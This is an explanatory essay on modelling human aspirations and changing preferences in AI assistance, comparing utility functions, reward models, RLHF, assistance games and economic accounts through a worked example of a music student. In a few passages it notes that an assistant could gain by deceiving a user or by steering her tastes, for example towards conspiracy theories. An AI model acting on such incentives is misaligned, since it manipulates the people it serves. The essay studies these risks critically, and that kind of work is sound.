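# Formalising Human Aspirations: Alternatives to Fixed Preferences for Systems That Assist People

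## What aspirations are and what preference models assume

An aspiration is a long-term pursuit of something a person does not yet fully value or understand, and their values change as they pursue it. People aspire to a love of music, a vocation or a better character. This sense of the term comes from the philosopher Agnes Callard, whose book *Aspiration* tries to explain how people get themselves to care about things they do not yet care about. Most mathematical theories of how an AI assistant should help someone instead describe the person by a fixed ranking of outcomes, and the assistant's job is to learn that ranking and act on it.

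*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) describes Bill, who has never cared for classical music but is trying to learn to. Bill takes a music appreciation class, plays one piece every night before bed and buys a symphony subscription, all of which takes away from things Bill already cares about. If we replace Bill with a student and add some numbers, the case becomes simple enough to calculate with.

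The student has ten evenings to fill with music. At the start, she scores an evening of classical listening at −1 and an evening of pop at 2. Three evenings of guided listening, each counted as a classical evening, change her taste, and from then on she scores classical at 5 and pop at 1. Left alone, she plays pop every evening and her taste doesn't change. These numbers are fictional, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

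| | Evening of classical | Evening of pop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the guided listening | −1 | 2 |
| After the guided listening | 5 | 1 |

### Three features of an aspiration

This is an aspiration because the student's values change, neither she nor anyone else can easily measure where they are heading, and other people help shape them.

The student's change involves more than the scores show. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, Callard takes valuing something to involve believing that it is good, being emotionally sensitive to it, being disposed to see it as a source of reasons to act, and sensing that all of these are warranted. The student may well have the belief on the first evening, just as most people believe opera is valuable without caring about it, but she lacks the rest. A single number such as 5 doesn't distinguish between these components. Changes in preference are not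 unusual. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that preferences change with age, hunger, the approach of a decision, and the act of choosing itself. After a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain, as a beginner's tends to be.

Measurement is harder. If asked why he listens, Bill can cite the intrinsic value of music, but Callard thinks his answer will sound hollow because he does not yet appreciate that value. People often misjudge what will make them better off, and *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, treats this as a reason for AI systems to express uncertainty. The student's problem is more specific. On the first evening the 5 does not exist yet, so even a better questionnaire could not find it. Even the −1 is less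 reliable than it looks, since asking about a preference is itself an influence. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people expressed different preferences depending on whether they were asked to choose between options, rate them or price them.

On Callard's account, aspirants look for mentors because they cannot do the work alone, though they don't want to hand it over either. In the podcast episode *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (Conversations with Tyler, 2018), she accepted that aspiration is imitative and that imitators often go wrong, but saw no other way to learn. If an AI assistant chooses the recordings for the student's guided evenings, it helps shape her, as the people around her do. Kanwal and Tran open with the claim, for which they cite no study, that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They do cite a network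 experiment in which simple automated agents raised cooperation across the whole group by encouraging it between particular pairs of participants.

### Goals, plans and ambitions

A goal, in the sense easiest for computer scientists to formalise, is a condition that the world either meets or fails to meet, such as "attend five concerts by June". The student could attend all five and still dislike the music. A plan is a sequence of steps, perhaps with gaps to fill in later, such as her schedule of guided evenings. She could complete the whole schedule without her taste changing. Goals and plans can both serve an aspiration, but neither specifies the change in values that the aspiration is for.

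Ambition is closer to aspiration. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Callard defined it as an attempt at a large change whose value one fully grasps in advance, such as becoming president or making a million dollars. The ambitious person wants to satisfy desires, while the aspirant wants to acquire them. The size of the change does not distinguish the two. In the essay, Callard also distinguishes aspiration from what Callard calls self-cultivation. While visiting relatives in Hungary, Callard, then a vegetarian, learned to eat and enjoy meat in order to be a good guest. Callard's taste changed, but Callard had valued hospitality from the start. Callard does not count drifting as aspiration either, because someone who travels around Europe hoping that a new outlook will turn up is not reaching for anything in particular.

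Callard told Marshall that ambition and aspiration can each turn into the other. An ambitious lawyer may discover that there is more to the profession than they expected, and an aspirant may fully grasp a value long before achieving it. An assistant that classifies a user's pursuit in the first week may therefore have it in the wrong category by the tenth.

Callard adds the condition that one can aspire only to what is in fact good, so the would-be gangster in the Conversations with Tyler episode counts as merely ambitious. A formal model would need an independent account of the good to apply this test, and the three features above do not include one. Those features also do not explain what makes the pursuit rational. Callard addresses this with a theory of "proleptic" reasons, which are reasons for pursuing a value one so far grasps only in part. Some AI researchers use "aspiration" in an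 unrelated sense, to mean a target level of some quantity that an AI system must reach rather than maximise.

### Preferences, utilities and rewards

The standard models start from a preference relation, which is one person's ranking of options. Write A ≽ B for "she finds A at least as good as B". She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent, written A ∼ B, if both hold. Theorists usually add two conditions:

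- Completeness: for any options A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

Completeness rules out the reply "I can't compare these", but people do give it. The entry on *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2006) distinguishes several situations in which they might. The person may only need to find out more or think harder, in which case there is one answer to reach. Several answers may be open, with nothing yet to settle which. Or the options may differ so much in kind that no answer is available. Suppose someone asks the student, on the first evening, to rank a life with Bach in it against one without, and she can't answer. Her case looks most like the second situation, since her eventual answer will depend on what she hears in the meantime.

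The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to trade it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with her original stamp and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she'll always pay something for a preferred stamp whatever has happened before, which is open to dispute. Transitivity also has counterexamples, such as a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent at every step, but the first and last cups are plainly not equal. The music student's rankings don't raise these problems when taken separately. Pop ranks above classical before the guided evenings and below it afterwards, and each ranking is complete and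 transitive.

A utility function u gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers:

u(A) ≥ u(B) if and only if A ≽ B.

For ranking alone, 0 and 100 would work as well as −1 and 2. The sizes of the numbers matter when outcomes are uncertain. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible results, with each result weighted by its probability.

EU(x) = Σ p(w) · u(x(w))

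Here w runs over the ways the world might turn out, p(w) is the probability of each, and x(w) is what option x leads to in that case. If a radio station plays classical on one evening in three and pop otherwise, then by the student's starting scores, her expected utility for tuning in is ⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × 2 = 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, including completeness and transitivity, can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. Theorists disagree about whether the numbers only summarise preferences or produce them.

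For a decision that unfolds over time, engineers usually swap the utility function for a reward function, which scores each action step by step. It sits inside a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting in stages. The model has four parts:

- a set of states s, the situations that can arise;
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
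- rewards R(s, a).

Many versions also include a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, the utility of a whole course of events ξ is the sum of its rewards:

U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

By the student's starting scores, ten evenings of pop come to 20 and ten of classical to −10.

"Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include any relevant history. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of a desire to keep a promise, which a reward function cannot express if the state doesn't record the promise. Similarly, an evening of classical music is worth −1 or 5 to the student depending on how many guided evenings she has had. Unless the state records that number, or her taste directly, R(s, a) must give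 the evening the same score in both cases.

### How assistants use these models

An assistant has to work backwards from what people do to what they want. The usual bridge is a formula for noisy choice, which machine-learning researchers call Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · EU(c))

The probability that a person makes choice c rises with its expected utility, and β sets how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. With β = 1 and her starting scores, the student would choose pop over classical about 95% of the time.

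Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind much of today's chatbot training, rests on this kind of inference. A language model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such picks to fit a reward model, which predicts the answer people would prefer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The person cannot decline to compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who must choose between options she finds incomparable will look less than fully rational to the machine, because she may pick differently next time. A change of taste can be misread in the same way. If a developer pooled the student's picks from before and after the guided evenings, the change in her taste would show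 up as noise.

The assistance game is a more careful design. Alan Fern and colleagues introduced it in 2014 and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, under different names. The person and the assistant are two players with one shared reward function, which only the person knows. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version that begins with a randomly chosen starting state s₁ and parameter θ, which specifies what the person wants. More broadly, θ can stand for her preference state, which is everything in her at a given moment that determines how she evaluates outcomes. At each step, the person takes an action aᴴ and the assistant takes an action aᴿ. Both receive the reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ). The assistant sees the states and actions but never θ, which it has to infer from what the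 person does.

This removes some of the faults of training on feedback. The assistant's score depends on what the person wants, not on her approval, so it gains nothing by fooling her. It also has a reason to find out more when it is unsure what she wants. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that this can work at some scale by building a version in Minecraft, where θ is the blueprint of a house, with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. A simulated builder working alone finished about 71% of the house in 200 block placements and removals. With the trained assistant, the pair finished about 80%, and the builder needed only 158 placements and removals. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant's help.

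A blueprint works well as θ because it is fixed and the person can look at it whenever she likes. In the game, θ is drawn at random before the first move, and the transition probabilities govern only the state of the world. The music student's preference state, however, changes after the third guided evening, and she cannot see beforehand what it will become. Since no action in the game can alter θ, the assistant also has no influence in the model over what the person wants, so a designer cannot use the model to specify which kinds of influence would be acceptable.

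Recent theory still assumes that the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states this explicitly. The human is also the informed player in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which gives the first provably efficient learning methods for games that repeat many times. Over a long run, the human and robot together achieve at least about 63% of what the best joint strategy would have achieved, and no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

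### How common the assumption is

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google and several other institutions, examines how common these habits are in the literature on aligning AI with human values. The researchers started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Two of the researchers assessed each paper using a list of questions. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described "values", and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. About 90% treated values as measurable, 87% relied on maximising utility, and 53% treated values as static.

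Some of these figures are more reliable than others. Readers agreed about 85% of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences and about 84% on whether it maximised utility, but only 51% on whether it treated values as static or dynamic. The "static" label also covered papers that did not explain how values change, so the 53% is only a rough estimate. The four starting papers all concern training from human preferences or feedback, so a search through their citations was bound to find many papers that rely on preferences. The review describes the mainstream method convincingly, but its percentages are probably too high for alignment research as a whole.

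The papers in that sample stop at 2024, but according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), most metrics and modelling techniques for language models still leave out preferences that adapt over time. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests how well 25 leading models track such changes, using 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation history. Events in the users' lives change some of their preferences, and later conversations mention the events without stating the new preferences. All 25 models did worse on preferences that had changed than on those that had not, and when they were wrong, they chose the outdated preference more often than chance would predict.

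## Testing whether a fixed utility function will do

A change in what someone chooses doesn't prove that her utility function has changed. The music student might play pop in January and Bach in March while wanting the same things throughout. She may have become a better listener, stopped putting off the guided evenings, or learned something about herself. A designer who can explain the change in one of these ways can still use all the mathematics of expected utility. Two more ambitious approaches also keep the function fixed. One makes taste an input to the function, and the other takes the function from an idealised version of the student.

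### Skill

The economist Alfred Marshall observed that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists can explain this without any change of taste. On their account, people don't get utility directly from what they buy. They combine purchases, time and skill to produce things such as music appreciation or social distinction, and the utility function ranks those products. For music, the model has three parts:

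U = U(M, Z)

Mⱼ = M(tⱼ, Sⱼ)

Sⱼ = h(Mⱼ₋₁, Mⱼ₋₂, …, Eⱼ)

M is music appreciation and Z is everything else she produces. Her appreciation in period j depends on her listening time tⱼ and on her stock of musical skill Sⱼ, which Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital". The stock grows with past appreciation and with education, Eⱼ. With a larger stock, she gets more appreciation from another hour of listening. The function U stays the same all her life.

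Nobody sells music appreciation, but it still has a cost, which economists call a shadow price:

πⱼ = w / MPⱼ − Aⱼ

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MPⱼ is the extra appreciation that one more hour produces, and Aⱼ is the value of the listening time that today's appreciation will save her later. As her skill grows, MPⱼ rises and the price tends to fall, so she consumes more appreciation, just as people buy more of other goods when those goods get cheaper.

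The student fits this model if −1 and 5 are what an evening of classical music yields to an untrained and a trained ear. The guided evenings are then an investment. Three of them yield −3 in total and the remaining seven yield 35, so she gets 32, compared with 20 from ten evenings of pop. With n evenings left, training yields 5n − 18 and pop yields 2n, so training is better only if she has more than six evenings left. Stigler and Becker argue similarly that the incentive to build musical skill declines as fewer years of life remain, so they expect a growing attachment to music to be stronger in the young.

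A commentary from the Mises Institute objects that Stigler and Becker eliminate changes of taste only by renaming them changes in consumption capital. The objection has some force, since Stigler and Becker accept that nobody can prove their thesis directly and defend it by its usefulness. But their model makes predictions that could turn out false. Listening time is more likely to grow with exposure if demand for music appreciation is elastic, meaning that it responds strongly to price, whereas heroin use grows with exposure if demand is inelastic. A higher price should therefore make habitual music listeners consume much less, while heroin users would mostly just spend more. *Demand* (2011), a chapter on the economics of culture, reports Italian survey data in which people who took part in musical activities listened to all kinds of music, while non-musicians listened selectively. That fits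 the model's account of musical skill, although people with broad tastes may also be more likely to take up an instrument.

The student's other score, for an evening of pop, falls from 2 to 1, which is hard to explain with this model. If classical music became easier for her to appreciate, that would explain why she plays less pop, but not why she gets less out of each pop evening. A designer would also have to assume that guided listening damages her ability to enjoy pop, and the Italian survey doesn't support that assumption.

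A more serious problem is that M is in her utility function from the beginning. In the model, she already values music appreciation as much as she ever will and lacks only the means of producing it. This describes a music lover who wants to learn to follow a fugue, but not Bill, the beginner in Callard's essay, who can't yet see what is good about the music. Stigler and Becker say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, and an aspiration raises the same question.

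The model also limits the kinds of influence a designer can describe. Stigler and Becker treat advertising as raising how much people believe, rightly or wrongly, they are getting from a product. They also conclude that someone who takes heroin with accurate foresight of the consequences is better off than if others had prevented it. A designer using this model could describe an assistant that misleads the student or wastes her skill, but not one that changes what she cares about.

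If the student knew her own production function, she would have started the guided evenings without help, since 32 is more than 20. But when left alone she plays pop every evening, and a defender of fixed utility still has to explain why.

### Time

Maybe she does intend to start, only not tonight. Stigler and Becker had little patience with this sort of explanation. They wrote that they knew of no significant behaviour that time preference had illuminated. Later economists disagreed, and Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, list ten well-documented regularities in how people make choices over time, among them procrastination and reversals of preference. The model that behavioural economists use most often is present bias:

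Uₜ = uₜ + βδuₜ₊₁ + βδ²uₜ₊₂ + βδ³uₜ₊₃ + …

The factor δ discounts each further period a little more, as in ordinary discounting. The factor β, when it is below 1, marks down everything that isn't happening now by the same proportion. (It is unrelated to the β in the Boltzmann formula for noisy choice.)

Suppose an effort costs 6 on the day and brings a benefit of 10 the day after, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Seen from a week earlier, both the cost and the benefit lie in the future:

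0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2

So she plans to make the effort. On the day itself, only the benefit is still in the future:

−6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1

Laibson (2018) uses a model in which a person chooses how hard to work. Effort e has an immediate disutility of ½e² and a later benefit of e, and the person weights later payoffs by β relative to immediate ones. When planning ahead, they maximise β(e − ½e²) and choose e = 1. When the time comes, they maximise βe − ½e² and choose e = β. If β is one half, they do half the work they planned.

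The student can get stuck in the same way. Let β be 0.4 and δ be 1, and suppose that she counts each future evening at the score it will have when it arrives. On the first evening her options look like this:

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start the guided evenings tonight | −1 + 0.4 × 33 | 12.2 |
| Play pop tonight and start tomorrow | 2 + 0.4 × 27 | 12.8 |
| Never start | 2 + 0.4 × 18 | 9.2 |

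She decides to start tomorrow. The next evening, starting immediately is again 0.6 worse than waiting one more day. After three such evenings only seven are left, and starting the next day is no better than never starting. She ends up with ten evenings of pop, even though she sincerely planned her first guided evening three times. An assistant could help her by letting her commit to a guided evening the day before, and it wouldn't need a theory of changing values to do so.

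Present bias fits into a fixed-utility framework because the person wants the same things on both days and changes her mind only about when to make the sacrifices they require. The plan she makes when all the consequences are still in the future is an obvious candidate for the standard, and economists who use the model commonly judge welfare by it, which amounts to setting β to 1. But the formula doesn't determine whether that plan should count for more than her later choice. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present focus" because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake, and they list the right welfare criterion among the field's open questions. They also point out that present-focused choices can come from preferences that are consistent over time, for example in someone who finds it unpleasant to resist temptation.

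The calculation for the student worked only because it assumed she would have evenings worth 5. Her starting scores value an evening of classical music at −1, whether it is tonight or next month, so looking further ahead gives her no reason to sit through it. Even without present bias, she would plan ten evenings of pop. For her long-term plan to favour Bach, something other than present bias has to account for the value of 5.

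### Uncertainty

One suggestion is that the 5 was correct from the start and she didn't know it. Economists often separate what people want from what they believe. *Behavioral Public Economics* (Bernheim and Taubinsky, 2018) gives the example of a man who chooses a sour apple over a pear because he thinks the apple is sweet. He prefers sweet apples throughout, and only his belief about this one is wrong. The student may be similarly mistaken about herself.

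Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that she is someone who enjoys classical music at 5, and otherwise she is someone for whom it will stay at −1. A single evening of it then has an expected value of 6p − 1, which beats pop only if p is above one half. A trial is worth more than that, because it tells her what to do afterwards. Say the three guided evenings feel like −1 whichever kind of person she is, and by the end she knows the answer. She then has seven evenings of classical music at 5 or seven of pop at 2:

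−3 + 35p + 14(1 − p) = 11 + 21p

This beats 20 when p is above 3/7, or about 43%. If p is 45%, she should try the guided evenings, even though she would choose pop if she had only one evening.

This seems like sensible advice, and a designer could build an assistant that gives it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe models of this kind, in which the person has fixed preferences that she doesn't initially know and the assistant tries to satisfy them. They extend the idea to preferences that rest on false beliefs, where the assistant aims at what the person would want if she were better informed, and to preferences she would revise if she thought harder.

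The paper contrasts all of this with genuine value change, which happens through drift, through a person's own will, or through what philosophers call transformative experience. After a genuine change, the new preferences are in no sense better informed or more rational than the old ones. One of the paper's examples of voluntary change is practising an art form to appreciate it better, which is very close to what the student is doing.

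We can't tell from her choices which of the two has happened, because "pop, then three guided evenings, then Bach" fits both. Some hypothetical questions help more, such as whether the facts alone would have changed her mind. If a friend mentions that Tuesday's concert is an orchestral programme of songs she loves, and she immediately wants to go, she has learned something about the concert and her taste hasn't changed. It is much less likely that a list of facts about Bach would have had the same effect as the guided evenings.

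It also matters whether different training would have given her the opposite preference. Suppose three guided evenings of jazz would have left her scoring jazz at 5 and classical music at −1, while the classical evenings would have reversed those scores. If her later scores reveal preferences she had all along, she must always have preferred each kind of music to the other. No utility function over kinds of music can represent both preferences. A fixed function could still represent her preferences if it ranked combinations of music and training instead of music alone.

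If listening was already worth 5 to her on the first evening, she misjudged that evening while she was sitting through it. People do sometimes misjudge their own experience, but it seems more natural to say that the first evening was dull for her and later ones weren't.

Real cases will often mix changes in belief with changes in preference. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) agree that a shift caused only by new beliefs shouldn't generally count as a change in someone's reward function, but doubt that current methods of inferring preferences from behaviour can reliably separate the two. A designer who could separate them would still have to decide which beliefs to use when scoring outcomes. An assistant rewarded according to whatever the student believed could do better by deceiving her, so the designer would probably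 want to use accurate beliefs instead.

### A larger state

The next repair lets her taste change and records it in the state as θ. Each state is now a pair (s, θ), and a single reward function R, which stays fixed as θ changes, scores an action given both. The student's original table of scores looks like such a function.

The larger state improves prediction, because the transition probabilities can now describe how the guided evenings affect her, and a planner can take this into account. But it doesn't settle which taste should be used to score each step. As Carroll and colleagues explain in an appendix, each step starts with one taste, θₜ, and ends with another, θₜ₊₁, and the step may score differently under the two. The third guided evening scores −1 under the taste the student arrives with and 5 under the taste she leaves with, and the designer has to enter a single number for it.

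Most people would use the taste she has at the time. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting objective "real-time reward", and they stress that it is one option among several, which a designer could adopt without noticing. The same four cells can be filled in other ways:

| Taste that does the scoring | Classical, before | Pop, before | Classical, after | Pop, after | Best use of ten evenings |
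|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The taste she has at the time | −1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Guided evenings, then classical (32) |
| Her starting taste | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 | Pop throughout (20) |
| Her trained taste | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | Classical throughout (50) |

Every row is a fixed reward function over the larger state and satisfies the usual mathematical requirements. An assistant built on her starting taste would have a reason to keep her away from the guided evenings. One built on her trained taste would count even the first dull evening as a success. Scoring by her taste at the time rewards any change that makes her easier to please, though it may look like a fair compromise. If three unpleasant evenings could leave her scoring the hum of a refrigerator at 9, that plan would total 60, well above the total for Bach.

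Carroll and colleagues also prove that a fixed function is always available once someone has chosen a standard for judging a whole course of events. In their construction, the state contains the entire history, including every change of taste. The reward is zero until the last step, when it equals the score the chosen standard gives that history. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same best policies as the original problem with changing tastes. A fixed function can therefore nearly always represent the problem, but knowing this doesn't help anyone choose the standard.

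A designer also can't work out the standard from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues compare two invented cases. In one, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want them now but would welcome them once he had become a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana, who is tired, to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has some energy she is glad of it and wants to be nudged in future. In both cases, the first push scores −100 by the person's current taste, and each further push scores 100 by their later taste. The rest of the mathematics is also identical. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but would be much less worried about it nudging Diana, yet a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

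One could reply that the model leaves out whatever makes Bob's case worse, and that a complete description would include it. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but they doubt that anyone could elicit and encode everything relevant in practice, especially for a system that works across many parts of someone's life. That seems right. A fuller description would also have to include a judgement about what makes one change of taste better than another, and the designer would have to make that judgement before a larger state could record it.

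### Idealisation

Maybe neither the beginner nor the trained listener should judge. Philosophers who hold ideal-advisor theories give the job to an improved version of the person, who has full information and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) contains an influential version, in which the standard is what this improved self would want the actual person to want in her actual circumstances. Those circumstances matter because a fully informed student might love late Beethoven quartets and still want her beginner self to start with something easier.

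Economists have a more modest version of this idea, which Bernheim and Taubinsky describe as behavioural revealed preference. An analyst who knows enough about how mistakes and biases turn preferences into choices can infer the preferences from the choices. The economist Robert Sugden has criticised such methods for assuming that each fallible person contains a rational agent with hidden preferences. Thoma (2020) replies that at least one choice-based framework survives the criticism, if economists rethink the normative reasons for using it. Bernheim and Taubinsky also report the more radical doubt that people may construct their judgements only when asked, so that there are no "true preferences" to recover. The student's case gives this doubt some force, because on the first evening there may be no liking for Bach underneath her errors.

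Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the best-known version in AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses A, but in an important sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second want his volition. The proposal extends this idea to an AI system that would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had developed further together, and would act where those wishes agree.

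Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition for humanity as a whole, and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a goal for extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it. But part of the idea applies to one person. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates the claim that a utility function is a useful model of people as they are from the claim that a given person's values would converge on some utility function if she had enough time and resources to reflect. Someone can reject the first claim and accept the second. The fixed function would then be the one the student would reach through reflection, whatever her preferences are now.

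Yudkowsky was well aware that extrapolation might not give a clear answer, and introduced three rough measures of the trouble:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. It would be large if the student could equally well end up loving Bach or jazz.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A student who wants to be at home during every concert, and at a concert whenever she is at home, is muddled.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. Fred needs only a look inside the box, while the student would need an education.

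Where spread is high, Yudkowsky wants the system to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He also wants it to be easier for a distant future self to veto something than to demand it. He is stricter with ordinary helpers, who shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree. By that rule, an assistant on the first evening could act on the student's existing wish to learn about classical music, but not on the love of Bach she might one day have.

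David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that a fully informed self is possible. To compare a life with Bach and a life with jazz, the student's ideal self would have to know from experience what each is like. If she lived one after the other, the first would affect how she experienced the second, and she would never find out what it is like to come to jazz without years of Bach behind her. If she instead forgot each life before starting the next and got all the memories back at the end, she would remember several outlooks that don't fit together, and she might have no single standpoint from which to weigh them.

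Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that how a piece of information strikes someone depends on her character and abilities. To take in everything, the student might have to become a very different person, and it isn't obvious why that person's wants should have authority over her. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum essay, illustrates the gap by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random pattern in Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, will eventually die out. An education long enough to turn the first into the second would replace most of what the hunter-gatherer cared about.

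Defenders can reply that Railton's version already allows the ideal self to have different tastes from the actual one, since she is giving advice and not choosing for herself. This answers the objection about the Beethoven quartets but not Sobel's, because the adviser still has to know what it is like to live each alternative before she can give any advice.

Rosati later offered her own remedy in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). The idealised self counts only if the actual person, when thinking reasonably well in the ordinary way, would care about the results of the idealising conditions. Yudkowsky's proposal similarly requires that people's wishes be extrapolated as they themselves would want. This restores some authority to the student, who might accept correction from a version of herself who had heard more music but not from one who had lived forty other lives.

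A more cautious defence doesn't require full information. The student needs advice about the next few months rather than a comparison of every possible life, and someone who knows her well and knows music could probably give it. People use the idea of an informed self this way in practice, and this version seems the most plausible. But each of these answers makes the utility function less fixed. If the student's present outlook determines which idealisation to use, the result can change when her outlook does. If the extrapolation is short, it may not settle whether Bach is worth it, which is the question the ideal self was supposed to answer.

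Carroll and colleagues also note that, in practice, nobody can put a person into the ideal state and ask her questions. An assistant would instead follow a guess about her ideal self, made by the assistant or its developers, and she may have no way to check it.

### When a fixed function is good enough

Plenty of help doesn't involve an aspiration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and know roughly how. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, is much more critical of fixed descriptions of human values but agrees that they often suit bounded tools that somebody monitors from outside. Spizzirri thinks the danger begins when the people and events a description is supposed to govern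 can no longer change it.

Carroll and colleagues give a more exact test. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every preference state the person could reach. A designer can check for this on a small model before building anything, by listing the tastes the student might end up with and working out the best plans for each. If one plan is best for all of them, changes in her taste don't affect what the assistant should do. Booking a cheap seat at a concert she has already chosen would probably pass this test. The ten evenings fail it, because the best plan is all pop by her starting taste and all classical by her trained one.

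That test should come first in the checklist, because a pass makes most of the other checks unimportant. If it fails, the remaining checks help to show whether skill, time or information can still explain the disagreement.

| What to check | A fixed function is good enough if | It is not good enough if |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | The same plan is best by every taste she might reach | Different tastes favour different plans |
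| Scope | The task is short and bounded, and she knows how to weigh its costs and benefits | The help lasts for months and spreads into other parts of her life |
| Skill | She already wants the result and is getting better at producing it | She doesn't yet see what is good about the result |
| Time | She disagrees with herself only about when to make the effort, and accepts the far-sighted plan as her standard | Even her far-sighted plan doesn't include the thing she is trying to value |
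| Information | Facts alone would change her mind, and the order in which she learned them wouldn't matter | Only training or experience would change her mind, and another training would lead to a rival verdict |
| Idealisation | She would readily accept the informed verdict if someone explained it to her | She would have to become a different person to accept it |
| Influence | The assistant has little effect on what she comes to value | The assistant helps determine which taste she ends up with |
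| Revision | She or someone else can correct the function as things change | The function stays as it was when she first answered questions about herself |

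## Reasons for pursuing something one does not yet value

The music student's starting scores put three guided evenings 9 points below three evenings of pop. If she starts the guided evenings anyway, she might be acting sensibly or making a mistake, and an assistant that can't tell which has no basis for encouraging her. A taste she doesn't have yet would justify the evenings. The philosopher L. A. Paul doubts that she can put a value on such a taste in advance, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubts that the usual idea of rational choice covers the biggest decisions. Callard thinks aspirants have a special kind of reason. Richard Pettigrew would have the student compromise between her present and future selves.

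### Choosing without knowing the value

Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that both teach a person something she could only learn by having them and change what she cares about most. In one example, someone gets the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already done it say they love it, but they now judge it as vampires, and a human can't imagine the life well enough to know what it would be worth to her.

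Having a child is an everyday example. Paul argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people naturally decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them, and that this way of choosing is not rational because they can't assign a utility to being a parent, which an expected-utility calculation requires. The same problem applies to deciding against a child. According to Callard, Paul even argues on similar grounds that someone who wants a child and can't have one is irrational to grieve, which many people will find hard to accept.

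In *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?*, Paul (2012) blames our ordinary way of choosing and holds that decision theory can handle such choices if people make them on a different basis. In the book, Paul proposes discovery as that basis. A person can choose an experience because she wants to find out what it is like and who she will become, whether or not she will enjoy it.

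Suppose the student puts a value d on finding out what a trained listener hears, and assumes that she'll go back to pop afterwards at the usual 2 an evening. The guided evenings are worth it if

−3 + d + 14 > 20

so d has to be more than 9. The calculation doesn't use the 5 at all. A formal model of Paul's proposal would therefore need a reward for finding out, separate from the reward for enjoyment, and it would leave the utility of the new life blank until the person had lived some of it.

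Callard objects that this reason is too general, because the same wish for new preferences would justify having a child or emigrating. It would also justify three evenings of jazz or throat singing. A designer could give each discovery its own d, but would then have to explain why discovering Bach is worth more to the student than discovering throat singing, which is most of what we wanted to explain in the first place.

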